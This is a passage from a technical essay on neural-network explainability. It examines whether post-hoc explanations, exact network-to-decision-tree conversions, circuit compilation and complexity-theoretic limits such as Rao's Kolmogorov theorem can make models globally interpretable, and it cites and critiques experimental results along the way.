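The first premise also conflicts with the fifth if it covers every post-hoc method. Suppose an engineer trains a network and then converts it into an equivalent decision tree. The tree is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate method produced it after training. If post-hoc explanations could only be approximate, no such conversion could succeed. The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that the post-hoc methods in common use are inexact or incomplete, which the evidence does support.

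### Why local explanations do not add up to a global one

It is tempting to think that enough local explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, would together describe the whole model. The two-of-three loan rule shows why they might not, even if each is accurate. Consider three applicants and ask which single change would reverse the decision:

- An applicant who meets all three conditions is approved, and no single change reverses that.
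- An applicant with income and a clean record but no savings is approved. Losing either the income or the record would reverse the decision, but gaining savings would make no difference.
- An applicant with income alone is refused. Gaining a clean record or savings would reverse the decision, but losing the income would make no difference.

All of this is true, but anyone who generalises from one applicant to the next will make mistakes. Savings are irrelevant to the second applicant but could get the third a loan. To combine such explanations, a reader needs to know exactly which cases each one covers. With forty conditions, a full collection could become as unwieldy as the lookup table of past applicants.

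A global surrogate can also fit the overall pattern but get the local behaviour wrong. In *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. Their explanations consist of altered cases. For example, a bank refuses an applicant with debts of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. Cutting her debts to 20,000 would not change the decision, but raising her salary to 70,000 would. A surrogate is consistent with this explanation if it also refuses the original applicant and the one with lower debts, and approves the one with the higher salary.

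Small decision trees trained to imitate neural networks on six datasets were consistent with the networks' local explanations in 4.5% to 64.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. The two highest figures came from datasets where the explanation method had found no change that would reverse a decision, so the trees had one fewer check to pass. On the other four, the highest figure was 33.6%.

Some of these trees were poor imitations of their networks. On credit-card data, the tree was 48.6% accurate and the network 69.4%. But even on a medical dataset, where the tree was nearly as accurate as the network (92.0% against 96.1%), it was consistent with only 22.5% of the local explanations. Pedapati and colleagues then built trees from the local explanations. This improved consistency on all six datasets, though only to 7.0% for credit cards.

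### Rudin's argument about faithful explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations are too inexact for decisions such as parole. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who don't know when it is wrong cannot trust it or the black box. This overstates the difficulty a little, because anyone with access to both the explanation model and the black box can run them on the case in question and see whether they agree.

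Even when the two models agree on an answer, they may reach it from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race may affect COMPAS scores only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that predicts arrest from race could match many of the scores and still misrepresent how COMPAS produces them.

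Rudin's most general argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original any more. The claim is too strong as stated, because the two-of-three rule is a completely faithful explanation of the loan neuron with the untidy weights. The rule doesn't make those weights any easier to read, but the bank could throw the neuron away and use the rule instead. Her argument therefore shows only that either the explanation is wrong for some inputs or the black box is unnecessary for making predictions.

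In the second case, explaining a black box and designing a transparent one become the same task. The notation of Guidotti and colleagues makes this easy to see. Let T be the procedure that trains the network on the dataset D, and let f be a procedure that turns the network into a readable equivalent. Then

L(D) = f(T(D), D)

is a learner of the kind that transparent box design requires, and its predictor is exactly as accurate as the network. With an inexact f, the same recipe still returns a readable model, but its accuracy may be lower. If a network is right in 95% of cases and there are two possible labels, a surrogate with 90% fidelity could be right in as few as 85%.

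A transparent model learned directly from the data may not match any network. Rudin wants people to build such models from the start, and her argument gives no reason to make them equivalent to a deep network.

Full equivalence would, however, prevent the mistake she sees in the COMPAS case. A surrogate can use race in place of age and criminal history only because the three are correlated in real records. The set of all possible inputs includes pairs of people who differ only in race. If COMPAS gives both members of every such pair the same score, an equivalent model must too. But an equivalent model can still compute its outputs differently from the original. The loan neuron adds up three numbers, while the equivalent tree tests the conditions one at a time. This difference might matter to an engineer who wants to repair the network, though probably not to an applicant.

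### What people can do with an inexact explanation

Hatherley and colleagues reject the second premise, at least for medicine. They point out that human experts often give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Similarly, an inexact account of a diagnostic system could help a doctor predict what the system will do. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input.

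In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues mention a weakness in the comparison with human experts. A manager might turn down a proposal and cite lack of money when she is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change her decision. A loan applicant given a similar explanation could spend a year fixing a problem that had not determined the outcome.

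Their evidence that explanations improve accuracy comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser et al., 2024). In one experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The heatmap marked places where a circuit board deviated from a faultless product, or the regions of an X-ray most relevant to the score.

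| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Workers: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Radiologists: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Workers: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Radiologists: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

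Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of defective or diseased cases that people caught and the share of normal cases that they passed. The heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer to decide with the heatmaps.

Hatherley and colleagues misdescribe the medical result. The 4.7 points are the gain of radiologists with heatmaps over radiologists without them, and both groups had the AI's score. Hatherley and colleagues present this as a gain over the black box alone, which was 1.6 points. They also quote a sentence from the study's discussion saying that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. This was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without.

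The heatmaps also did not help the radiologists find more disease. Both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The balanced accuracies imply that the share of healthy X-rays they cleared rose from about 68% to about 77%, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures for overruling are also less reliable than they look. The AI's detection rate and balanced accuracy imply that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, and the radiologists' worse result could be due to which five images those happened to be.

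Still, the experiments refute the claim that inexact explanations are always useless. A heatmap can direct a worker to a spot on a circuit board, where she can see for herself whether a component is missing. The map can help her without showing how the AI arrived at its score, so the benefit is weak evidence that anyone understood the AI better. Neither experiment included a transparent model, so they cannot show whether an exact explanation would have helped more.

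Results elsewhere are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite Jesus and colleagues (2021), who found that some explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse, and Vered and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations sometimes made people defer more to the machine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, found 53 studies in which explainability or the communication of uncertainty featured prominently, with both good and bad effects. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that explanations reduced people's errors in reading radiology reports even when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the risks are real and suggest ways to reduce them, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

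### What would close the gap

The second premise is false as a general claim, so how exact an explanation must be depends on what someone wants to use it for.

| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|
| Catch a mistake in one image | Where to look |
| Tell a refused applicant what to change | The network's response to changes she could make |
| Show that race alone never changes a decision | The effect of race for every possible applicant |
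| Predict the network's answer in any case | The network's answers to all possible inputs |
| Replace the network | Nothing about the network, as long as the new model is accurate |

Only predicting the network's answer in any given case requires a full readable equivalent. For the refused applicant, the bank can run the network on altered versions of her application and report which ones it would approve. This doesn't explain how the network works, but the answers are exact, unlike a surrogate's. To show that race alone never changes a decision, the bank needs a guarantee covering every possible applicant. A readable equivalent would provide that guarantee, but so would a proof of that single property, even if the rest of the network remained opaque.

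A global equivalent would serve all these purposes at once, and would also cover questions that nobody thought to ask when the bank installed the network. This is a good reason to want one, but it does not show that explanation is impossible without one. The advantage also depends on whether somebody can produce the equivalent and whether the people who need it can read it.

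## Exact equivalence between neural networks and decision trees

The third premise of the argument is that a model equivalent to the network leaves none of the gaps that an approximation leaves. Researchers have proved that an equivalent decision tree exists for many kinds of network, and some have written programs that build one. Whether such a tree closes the gap depends partly on what "equivalent" means, because people use the word for at least four relations between two models:

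- equal accuracy
- agreement on a sample of cases, or 100% fidelity
- the same output for every possible input, or functional equivalence
- the same internal steps

Each of these can hold without the next. Take the loan neuron, which approves anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions, and compare it with three other models on four past applicants (A for approve, R for refuse):

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
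|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | income, record | income | record | all three |
| Right decision | A | A | R | A |
| Loan neuron | A | R | R | A |
| "Approve everyone" | A | A | A | A |
| "Approve if income and record" | A | R | R | A |
| Two-of-three tree | A | R | R | A |

The neuron and the "approve everyone" rule both classify three of the four applicants correctly, but they give different decisions for applicants 2 and 3.

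The rule "approve if income and record" gives the same result as the neuron for all four people in the sample. However, the rule would reject someone with income and savings but no clean record, while the neuron would approve them. Nobody in the sample fits that description, so the difference doesn't show.

The two-of-three tree gives the same answer as the neuron for all eight kinds of applicant, but it uses different steps and sometimes stops after checking two conditions.

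### Turning a network into a tree

The exact conversion relies on each ReLU neuron being either on, when it outputs its weighted sum unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and off for that input.

Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
class 1 if h1 − h2 > 0, otherwise class 0
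```

For instance, x1 could be a loan applicant's income and x2 her repayment record, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with class 1 meaning approval. For any fixed pattern, the ReLUs disappear and an ordinary formula remains:

| h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | x2 − x1, which is negative here | 0 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1, which is positive here | 1 |
| on | on | (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 − 1 | 1 if x2 > 0.5 |

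The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Within each region the network is just a weighted sum plus a constant, and only the switch from one region to another makes it non-linear. A tree can therefore reproduce the network by first finding out which neurons are on and then applying the right formula:

```
x1 + x2 > 1?
├─ no:  class 0
└─ yes: x1 > x2?
        ├─ no:  class 1
        └─ yes: x2 > 0.5?
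                ├─ yes: class 1
                └─ no:  class 0
```

The top test checks whether h1 is on. If h1 is off, h1 − h2 cannot be positive, so the tree can stop there. The next test checks whether h2 is on, and the last applies the formula for the region where both are on.

The network and the tree classify two example applicants the same way. For (0.9, 0.6), the network computes h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.3, and the difference of 0.2 gives class 1. In the tree, 1.5 exceeds 1, 0.9 exceeds 0.6, and 0.6 exceeds 0.5, which also gives class 1. For (0.9, 0.3), the network computes h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.6, and the difference of −0.4 gives class 0. In the tree, this applicant passes the first two tests and fails the last, which also gives class 0.

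The same method works for deeper networks. The tree tests the neurons of the first layer first, because their weighted sums depend only on the input. Once a path has settled which of those neurons are on, each weighted sum in the second layer is also a plain formula in the original inputs, and the tree can test it in turn. In matrix notation, with W₀, W₁ and so on for the weights of successive layers, the formulas are

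D₀ = W₀  and  Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁

where Aᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in layer i that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. (An extra input that always equals 1 takes care of the constants.) The matrix Dᵢ holds the effective weights, which express the sums in the next layer directly in terms of the input. They differ from path to path, so a single neuron deep in the network can turn into thousands of different tests in the tree.

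These tests can combine several features, while an ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time. "Is income plus repayment record above 1?" combines two, and in a network with 54 inputs each test can combine all 54. Researchers call such trees oblique or multivariate. An ordinary tree could not match the two-neuron network exactly, because single-feature tests can only cut the square of possible applicants into rectangles. Part of the border between approval and refusal is diagonal, so an ordinary tree would have to approximate it with a staircase.

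The tree is also more complicated than the function it computes. If x1 + x2 is above 1 and x1 does not exceed x2, then x2 must be above 0.5. The network therefore approves exactly the applicants for whom x1 + x2 > 1 and x2 > 0.5, and a tree with only those two tests gives the same class for every input. The longer tree compares income with repayment record only because the network has a neuron that does so.

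### Which networks have an equivalent tree

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gave this construction for networks whose activation functions are piecewise linear (made of straight segments), such as ReLU. He concluded that such networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of the black box is obsolete. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a similar theorem that a fully connected ReLU network with a single output produces the same output as the corresponding tree for any input.

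Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give the most general treatment in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. They criticise earlier work for gaps in the mathematics, such as omitted constants, and extend the proof to two other common kinds of network. One is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A convolutional layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer with many repeated weights and many zeros, so the conversion can treat it as one. These networks often contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small group. A tree can find the largest by comparing the values in pairs, which takes up to six comparisons for a group of four.

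A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its output back in. Its equivalent decision tree needs a level for every neuron at every step. For a network with 12 hidden neurons that reads 100 steps, the tree would need 1,200 levels.

The proofs exclude much of what engineers use today. Sigmoid and tanh, two common activation functions, are smooth curves without straight segments, so their neurons have no finite set of states to test. Aytekin's construction would need an infinitely wide tree for them. Monke and colleagues suggest approximating each curve with short straight segments, but then the tree is no longer exact, and every extra segment adds branches. A smooth function used only on the output layer is not a problem, because one can apply it to the tree's output.

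Neither proof covers attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. An attention layer multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its output is not a weighted sum of the inputs even if every neuron's state is fixed. The title *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* therefore overstates the result, at least for the networks behind current language models.

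Some conversions are described as equivalent without any such theorem. In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) run each input in a set through the network, then work backwards from the output, keeping only the connections that carry a "sufficiently relevant" value to the next neuron. The connections kept for each input form a decision path, and their program merges the paths into a tree.

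Dropping small values can change the answer. Suppose a neuron switches on when its weighted sum exceeds 3.1. If one input contributes 3.0 and two others contribute 0.1 each, the total is 3.2 and the neuron is on, but without the two small contributions it would be off. A tree that ignores them cannot distinguish an applicant who has them from one who doesn't, although the network can.

Seidel and Borghoff built a prototype that reads trained networks with fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They leave out recurrent networks. They don't report tree sizes or how often the tree and the network agree, so the prototype shows that the procedure runs, but not that the resulting trees are equivalent to the networks.

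### From the proof to an actual tree

An equivalent tree provably exists, but it may be too large to build. A network with d ReLU neurons has up to 2ᵈ activation patterns, and each could need its own leaf. Aytekin points out that 64 filters in the first layer are already too many, since 2⁶⁴ is about 18 quintillion.

Many of these patterns can never occur. For example, if x must be above 2 to reach a certain point in the tree, a later test of whether x is above 1 has only one possible answer, so removing the other branch doesn't change any output. Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² and cut its tree from 16 leaves to 5 this way.

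Monke and colleagues use a cheaper method in their program, which they call RENTT. It runs the available records through the network and builds only the branches that at least one record uses. They converted nine trained networks, with these results:

| Task | Neurons in hidden layers | Performance of network and tree | Nodes in pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | 8, 4 | error 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 39 |
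| Weighted sum of three numbers | 8, 4 | error 2.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 |
| Progression of diabetes | 8, 4 | error 0.03 | 201 |
| House prices in California | 8, 4 | error 0.015 | 159 |
| Species of iris | 8, 4 | accuracy 77% | 114 |
| Diagnosis of diabetes | 8, 4 | accuracy 75% | 169 |
| Quality of wine | 8, 4 | accuracy 92% | 68 |
| Acceptability of a car | 8, 4 | accuracy 94% | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 64, 32 | accuracy 88% | 7,638,684 |

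The error is the mean squared error, and in every row the network and the tree have the same figure.

A network with 12 hidden neurons has up to 4,096 patterns, so trees with 39 to 398 nodes are much smaller than they could have been. The last network is only eight times as large, but its tree has more than seven million nodes. It predicts the type of forest on small plots of land in the Rocky Mountains from 54 facts about each plot. The dataset has 581,012 plots, so the tree has about 13 nodes per plot. If the network has one output for each of the seven forest types, it has only about 5,800 weights and constants, which is tiny by current standards.

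*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows why a network can be much more compact than an equivalent decision tree. In the type of network it introduces, M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the tree's branches share the neurons' parameters, which a tree written out in full has to repeat.

The two simplest tasks in the table also produce trees much larger than the tasks require. The absolute value of x needs one test, whether x is above zero, and two formulas, x and −x. That makes three nodes, but the converted tree has 39. The weighted sum, 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, needs no test, but its tree has 48 nodes. The networks learned these functions only approximately, so an exact copy of them may need a few extra pieces. But the tasks are so simple that most of the trees' size must come from the way the networks happened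 to be built and trained.

The pruning also weakens the equivalence. Suppose every applicant in a bank's records scored at least as high on repayment as on income, both measured from 0 to 1. Pruning the two-neuron tree with these records would remove the "yes" branch of the test "x1 > x2?", leaving no path for a new applicant with values (0.9, 0.6). Monke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A program could add the missing branch when needed, but it would need the original network's weights, so the bank would have to keep the network.

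RENTT's theorem covers every input, but the pruned trees its program produces are guaranteed to agree with the network only on the records used to prune them. Monke and colleagues pruned with both the training and the test records, so agreement on the test set does not show how often a new case would have no path through the tree. They also cite the matching error and accuracy figures as evidence of equivalence, but equal accuracy is weak evidence, as "approve everyone" showed.

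Monke and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and a similar method called BreakDown to the network and its tree for every task except Forest Cover Type, where memory ran short. The scores often did not match. BreakDown's scores for the iris network and its tree differed by 226% on average, relative to the typical size of a score. Monke and colleagues treat this as evidence against the explanation methods. But these methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they should give two functionally equivalent models the same scores, apart from random variation. They work by altering the inputs, and an altered input can easily produce a pattern that no record had. Some of the mismatch could therefore have arisen because the pruned trees were not equivalent to the networks outside the data.

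The pruning also makes RENTT fast. Each record uses only one path, so the amount of data limits the size of the tree. RENTT's running time grew roughly with the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an older exact method by Nguyen and colleagues. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. A program that removed only impossible branches would keep the equivalence for every input, but they expect it to need much more time and memory. Their code handles only fully connected networks so far, although their proofs cover other types too.

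### Compiling a classifier into a circuit

A computer can also compile a classifier into an exactly equivalent Boolean circuit if the classifier's inputs and outputs are all yes or no. The circuit combines the inputs through operations such as AND, OR and NOT. One convenient form is the decision diagram, a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced this approach in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) for classifiers based on probabilities. Later work from the same group applied it to neural networks whose neurons output only yes or no.

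The loan neuron compiles into four tests:

```
1. steady income?    yes: go to 2       no: go to 3
2. clean record?     yes: approve       no: go to 4
3. clean record?     yes: go to 4       no: refuse
4. savings?          yes: approve       no: refuse
```

Savings decide the outcome both for an applicant with income but no clean record and for one with a clean record but no income. In the diagram, both applicants reach the same savings test, whereas the tree needs a separate copy of the test for each.

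The saving is small here but can be enormous. If a bank approved anyone who met at least 20 of 40 conditions, the decision tree would need about 269 billion leaves, while the diagram would need only 420 tests. The diagram stays small because it tracks only how many conditions the applicant has met so far, not which ones.

A program compiles a whole network by turning each neuron into a circuit and feeding the circuits of one layer into those of the next. This requires neurons that output yes or no, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks, whose neurons output numbers. The resulting circuit can also be large. With 40 unequal weights, very few applicants may be in the same position, in which case the branches rarely rejoin.

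The main purpose of such a circuit is to let a computer answer questions about the classifier. To find the share of all possible applicants that the loan neuron approves, the computer works backward from the end of the diagram. Half of those who reach the savings test pass it. Of those who reach test 2, half are approved immediately and half go on to the savings test, so three quarters are approved in total. Of those who reach test 3, one quarter are approved. Half of all applicants go to test 2 and half to test 3, so the neuron approves half of them overall, or four of the eight combinations. For the rule with 40 conditions, the same method would take 420 steps, instead of checking all 1.1 trillion combinations.

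A computer can use the diagram to find a smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, her income and clean record guarantee the decision, whatever her savings. The computer can also check whether changing only one feature, such as race, would change any applicant's decision.

### Whether an equivalent model explains the network

The third premise is true as far as outputs are concerned. But anyone who can run the network can already find its output for any input. The tree explains something only if people can learn more from it than they could by running the network.

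For a single decision, the tree's leaf gives the exact formula for the score. The applicant with values (0.9, 0.6) falls in the region where the score is 2x2 − 1, so a slightly higher income would make no difference to her score, and a slightly better repayment record would raise it. This explanation is correct and useful, but finding it doesn't require a tree. A gradient saliency map shows the same weights as the leaf, apart from their signs.

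Monke and colleagues set out to make networks understandable, but they describe their trees as "too complex to understand" and therefore reduce each one to feature-importance scores. For a single decision, a feature's contribution is its weight in the leaf multiplied by its value. They call these scores the ground truth and find that LIME, SHAP and BreakDown give different scores, which are off by 153% to 549% on tasks that involve predicting a number.

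The scores follow exactly from the network, but they are not the only correct measure of importance. Monke and colleagues concede that people interpret importance in different ways. For the absolute value of x, SHAP's scores are also accurate and differ from theirs only by a constant, because SHAP measures from the average output of 0.5 and their method measures from zero.

Summarising a whole tree also loses information. In the absolute-value example, the effect of x is −1 in one region and +1 in the other. The average effect across the two regions is zero, which would suggest that x does not matter, although it is the only input.

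Exact statements that cover many cases do not require a tree either. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes conditions that guarantee a network will give a particular answer. For the two-neuron network, one such condition is "x1 above 0.5 and x2 above 0.6", which guarantees class 1. The program starts from a single case and uses a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints to prove that the network cannot classify it differently. It then extracts from the proof a more general condition that still guarantees the answer.

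For a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, one version of the method produced conditions with 51 inequalities on average, in 0.04 seconds per patient. Simplifying them cut the average to 3.8 inequalities but took about 17 seconds. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the conditions contained 209 inequalities, and the program could not simplify them within its two-hour limit. These guarantees are as reliable as those from an equivalent tree, but each covers only part of the input space, and they can be just as hard to read.

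Decision trees can also be converted into neural networks, which is another reason not to equate equivalence with explanation. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) describes how to turn an oblique decision tree into a ReLU network that makes exactly the same decisions. Someone who has seen only the network's weights does not understand it just because an equivalent readable tree exists; they need the tree itself.

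An exact tree can still show things that are hard to see in the weights. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks behaved like a single linear formula on the data, which suggests they were more complex than the task required. A tree can also record how many training cases reached each leaf, so an engineer can see where the network gives answers based on very little data.

Writing out the tree for the two-neuron example showed that one of the three tests was unnecessary. The rule "Approve if income plus repayment record is above 1 and the repayment record is above 0.5" explains the network much better than its weights do, but it came from simplifying the tree after the conversion. A person can simplify three tests on paper. A tree with 7.6 million nodes would require a program, and there may be no short version to find.

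## How large a transparent model must be

The fourth premise is that symbolic models are globally interpretable. For any particular network, this depends on whether a symbolic equivalent is small enough to follow and whether people understand it. The exact conversions by Monke and colleagues produced trees with 39 to 7.6 million nodes, but a network that converts to a large tree may still have a small symbolic equivalent. Size depends on both the function and the symbolic language used to write it.

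### One function, several sizes

The parity function outputs yes when an odd number of its inputs are yes, and no otherwise. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a decision tree for ten yes/no inputs must test all ten. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of inputs.

Rules do only slightly better. Suppose each rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, and the answer is "odd" if at least one rule applies. A rule that left out one input would cover pairs of cases that differ only in that input, and it would be wrong about one case in each pair. Every rule must therefore mention all ten inputs, so it covers a single combination. Half the combinations are odd, so the model needs 512 rules of ten conditions each.

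A decision diagram, whose branches can rejoin, needs only 19 tests: one for the first input and two for each of the other nine.

```
1.    input 1?     yes: go to 2b    no: go to 2a
2a.   input 2?     yes: go to 3b    no: go to 3a    (even so far)
2b.   input 2?     yes: go to 3a    no: go to 3b    (odd so far)
...
10a.  input 10?    yes: odd         no: even
10b.  input 10?    yes: even        no: odd
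```

A program needs one line, which counts the yeses and checks whether the total is odd. With twenty inputs, the tree grows to more than a million leaves and the diagram to 39 tests, while the program stays the same.

A neural network can be compact here too. If s is the number of yeses, then

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 9)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even, so ten hidden neurons are enough. An oblique tree, which can test several inputs together, can ask whether s is above 4. There are only 11 possible totals, so it needs no more than 11 leaves.

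Parity is an extreme case. Here it is next to two other functions of ten inputs, with the smallest possible model of each kind:

| The answer is yes if | Leaves in the tree | Rules | Tests in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one input is yes | 11 | 10 with one condition each | 10 |
| both inputs are yes in at least one of five pairs | 63 | 5 with two conditions each | 10 |
| the number of yeses is odd | 1,024 | 512 with ten conditions each | 19 |

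The second function needs half as many rules as the first, but its tree is almost six times as large. A tree may therefore be huge only because trees are the wrong language for the function.

The choice of language can also make a model look simpler than it is. The one-line parity program is short because programming languages have arithmetic built in, and most readers already know it. Somebody could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for an entire image classifier, but nobody would learn anything from that one-symbol description.

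### Why most functions have no short description

In any fixed language, most functions have no short description. A yes/no function of ten binary inputs gives an answer for each of 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits (one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on), and each can describe only one function. So fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these functions, or less than one in 16 million, have a description shorter than 1,000 bits.

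This is the same argument that ruled out a short equivalent for most networks that had memorised coin flips.

For a function with ten inputs, a table of all the answers takes 1,024 bits, the same as 128 characters of plain text. With forty inputs, the table takes about 137 gigabytes, and almost every function needs nearly that much space.

But a neural network is also a description, so the same limit applies to it. A network with 5,800 parameters of 32 bits each takes up about 186,000 bits, and networks of that size can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of forty inputs. A program that stores the weights and does the network's arithmetic is equivalent to the network and barely longer, so the counting argument gives no reason to expect a symbolic equivalent to be much longer than the network. A reader needs a much shorter one, and counting all possible functions does not show whether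 a particular trained network has one.

### Rao's theorem on simpler explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to set a limit for individual models. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Writing K(f) for the complexity of a model f, the theorem is that any explanation g with

K(g) < K(f) − c

differs from the model on at least one input. Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

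If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's function, which may be far shorter than the network. Rao's conclusion that no simpler representation can perfectly explain a model is therefore about that shortest program, though a reader could easily think it is about the network's size. The two-of-three rule describes the loan neuron exactly and is shorter than a list of its untidy weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule and the neuron compute the same function and so have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

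No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, as Rao acknowledges. An engineer who searches for a short equivalent of a network and finds none usually can't tell whether none exists or she missed one.

The theorem also guarantees only one input on which the explanation and the model disagree, and that input could be one that never occurs. Rao uses the theorem to argue that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error at once. That argument relies on the worst-case error, which for a yes/no classifier is the same whether the explanation is wrong about one input in a trillion or all of them. If "negligible" means that disagreements are rare, the theorem does not rule out achieving all three together.

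A separate theorem about random functions does address how often an explanation is wrong, but it is false as stated. Rao claims that for almost every random yes/no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation could store three quarters of the table and use the more common answer in the last quarter for all the inputs there. It would be wrong for at most half of that quarter, or one eighth of all inputs. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

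Rao also treats a function's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, although a short program can be very hard to follow. Suppose the ten yes/no inputs encode a number n in binary, and the answer is whether the nth digit of pi is odd. This function has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can compute it, however long that program takes to run. But few people could work out the 900th digit by hand in a reasonable time.

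### Learned functions and realistic inputs

A defender of symbolic equivalents can give the same reply here as for the memorised coin flips, that useful networks have learned real regularities. Rudin and others argue that simple and accurate models often exist for tables of data.

Regularity doesn't guarantee a readable description, though. The 60 million parameters of the 2012 ImageNet winner take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each. This is tiny compared with a table of every possible image, but the same amount of plain text would fill several hundred novels. The shortest equivalent program could be much smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

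The defender can also settle for a smaller model that matches the original only on realistic inputs. Suppose the ten inputs to the parity function are alarms, and in practice no two ever go off together. "Is any alarm on?" then always gives the right answer, and its tree has 11 leaves instead of 1,024. The smaller model will be wrong if two alarms ever do go off together.

A result by Rao supports this reply for functions whose numerical output changes only gradually with the inputs. One way to approximate such a function is to divide each feature's range into slices and store one output for each resulting box. With ten slices per feature, two features give 100 boxes and ten features give ten billion. But real data often fill only a small part of the space, and the explanation then needs only the boxes that contain data. If 1,000 features vary together so that ten numbers are enough to locate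 a case, the number of boxes grows as it would for ten features.

That is an enormous reduction, but ten billion boxes are still far too many to read, and the result is only an approximation. The calculation shows that this many boxes are enough, but they may not all be necessary. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 features needs only 1,001 numbers. Rao also tries to prove that the growth is unavoidable for every function of this kind, but a function that always returns the same number is a counterexample.

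### How hard it is to compute an explanation

One can also measure how much work a computer must do to answer questions about a model, rather than the model's size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if computers can answer such questions more easily for it. The paper compares three classes, all with yes/no inputs and outputs. The first is decision diagrams that never test a feature twice on the same path, a class that includes decision trees. The others are linear models with a threshold, like the loan neuron, and ReLU networks.

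| Question about one case | Trees and diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the cases that share these facts get a yes? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

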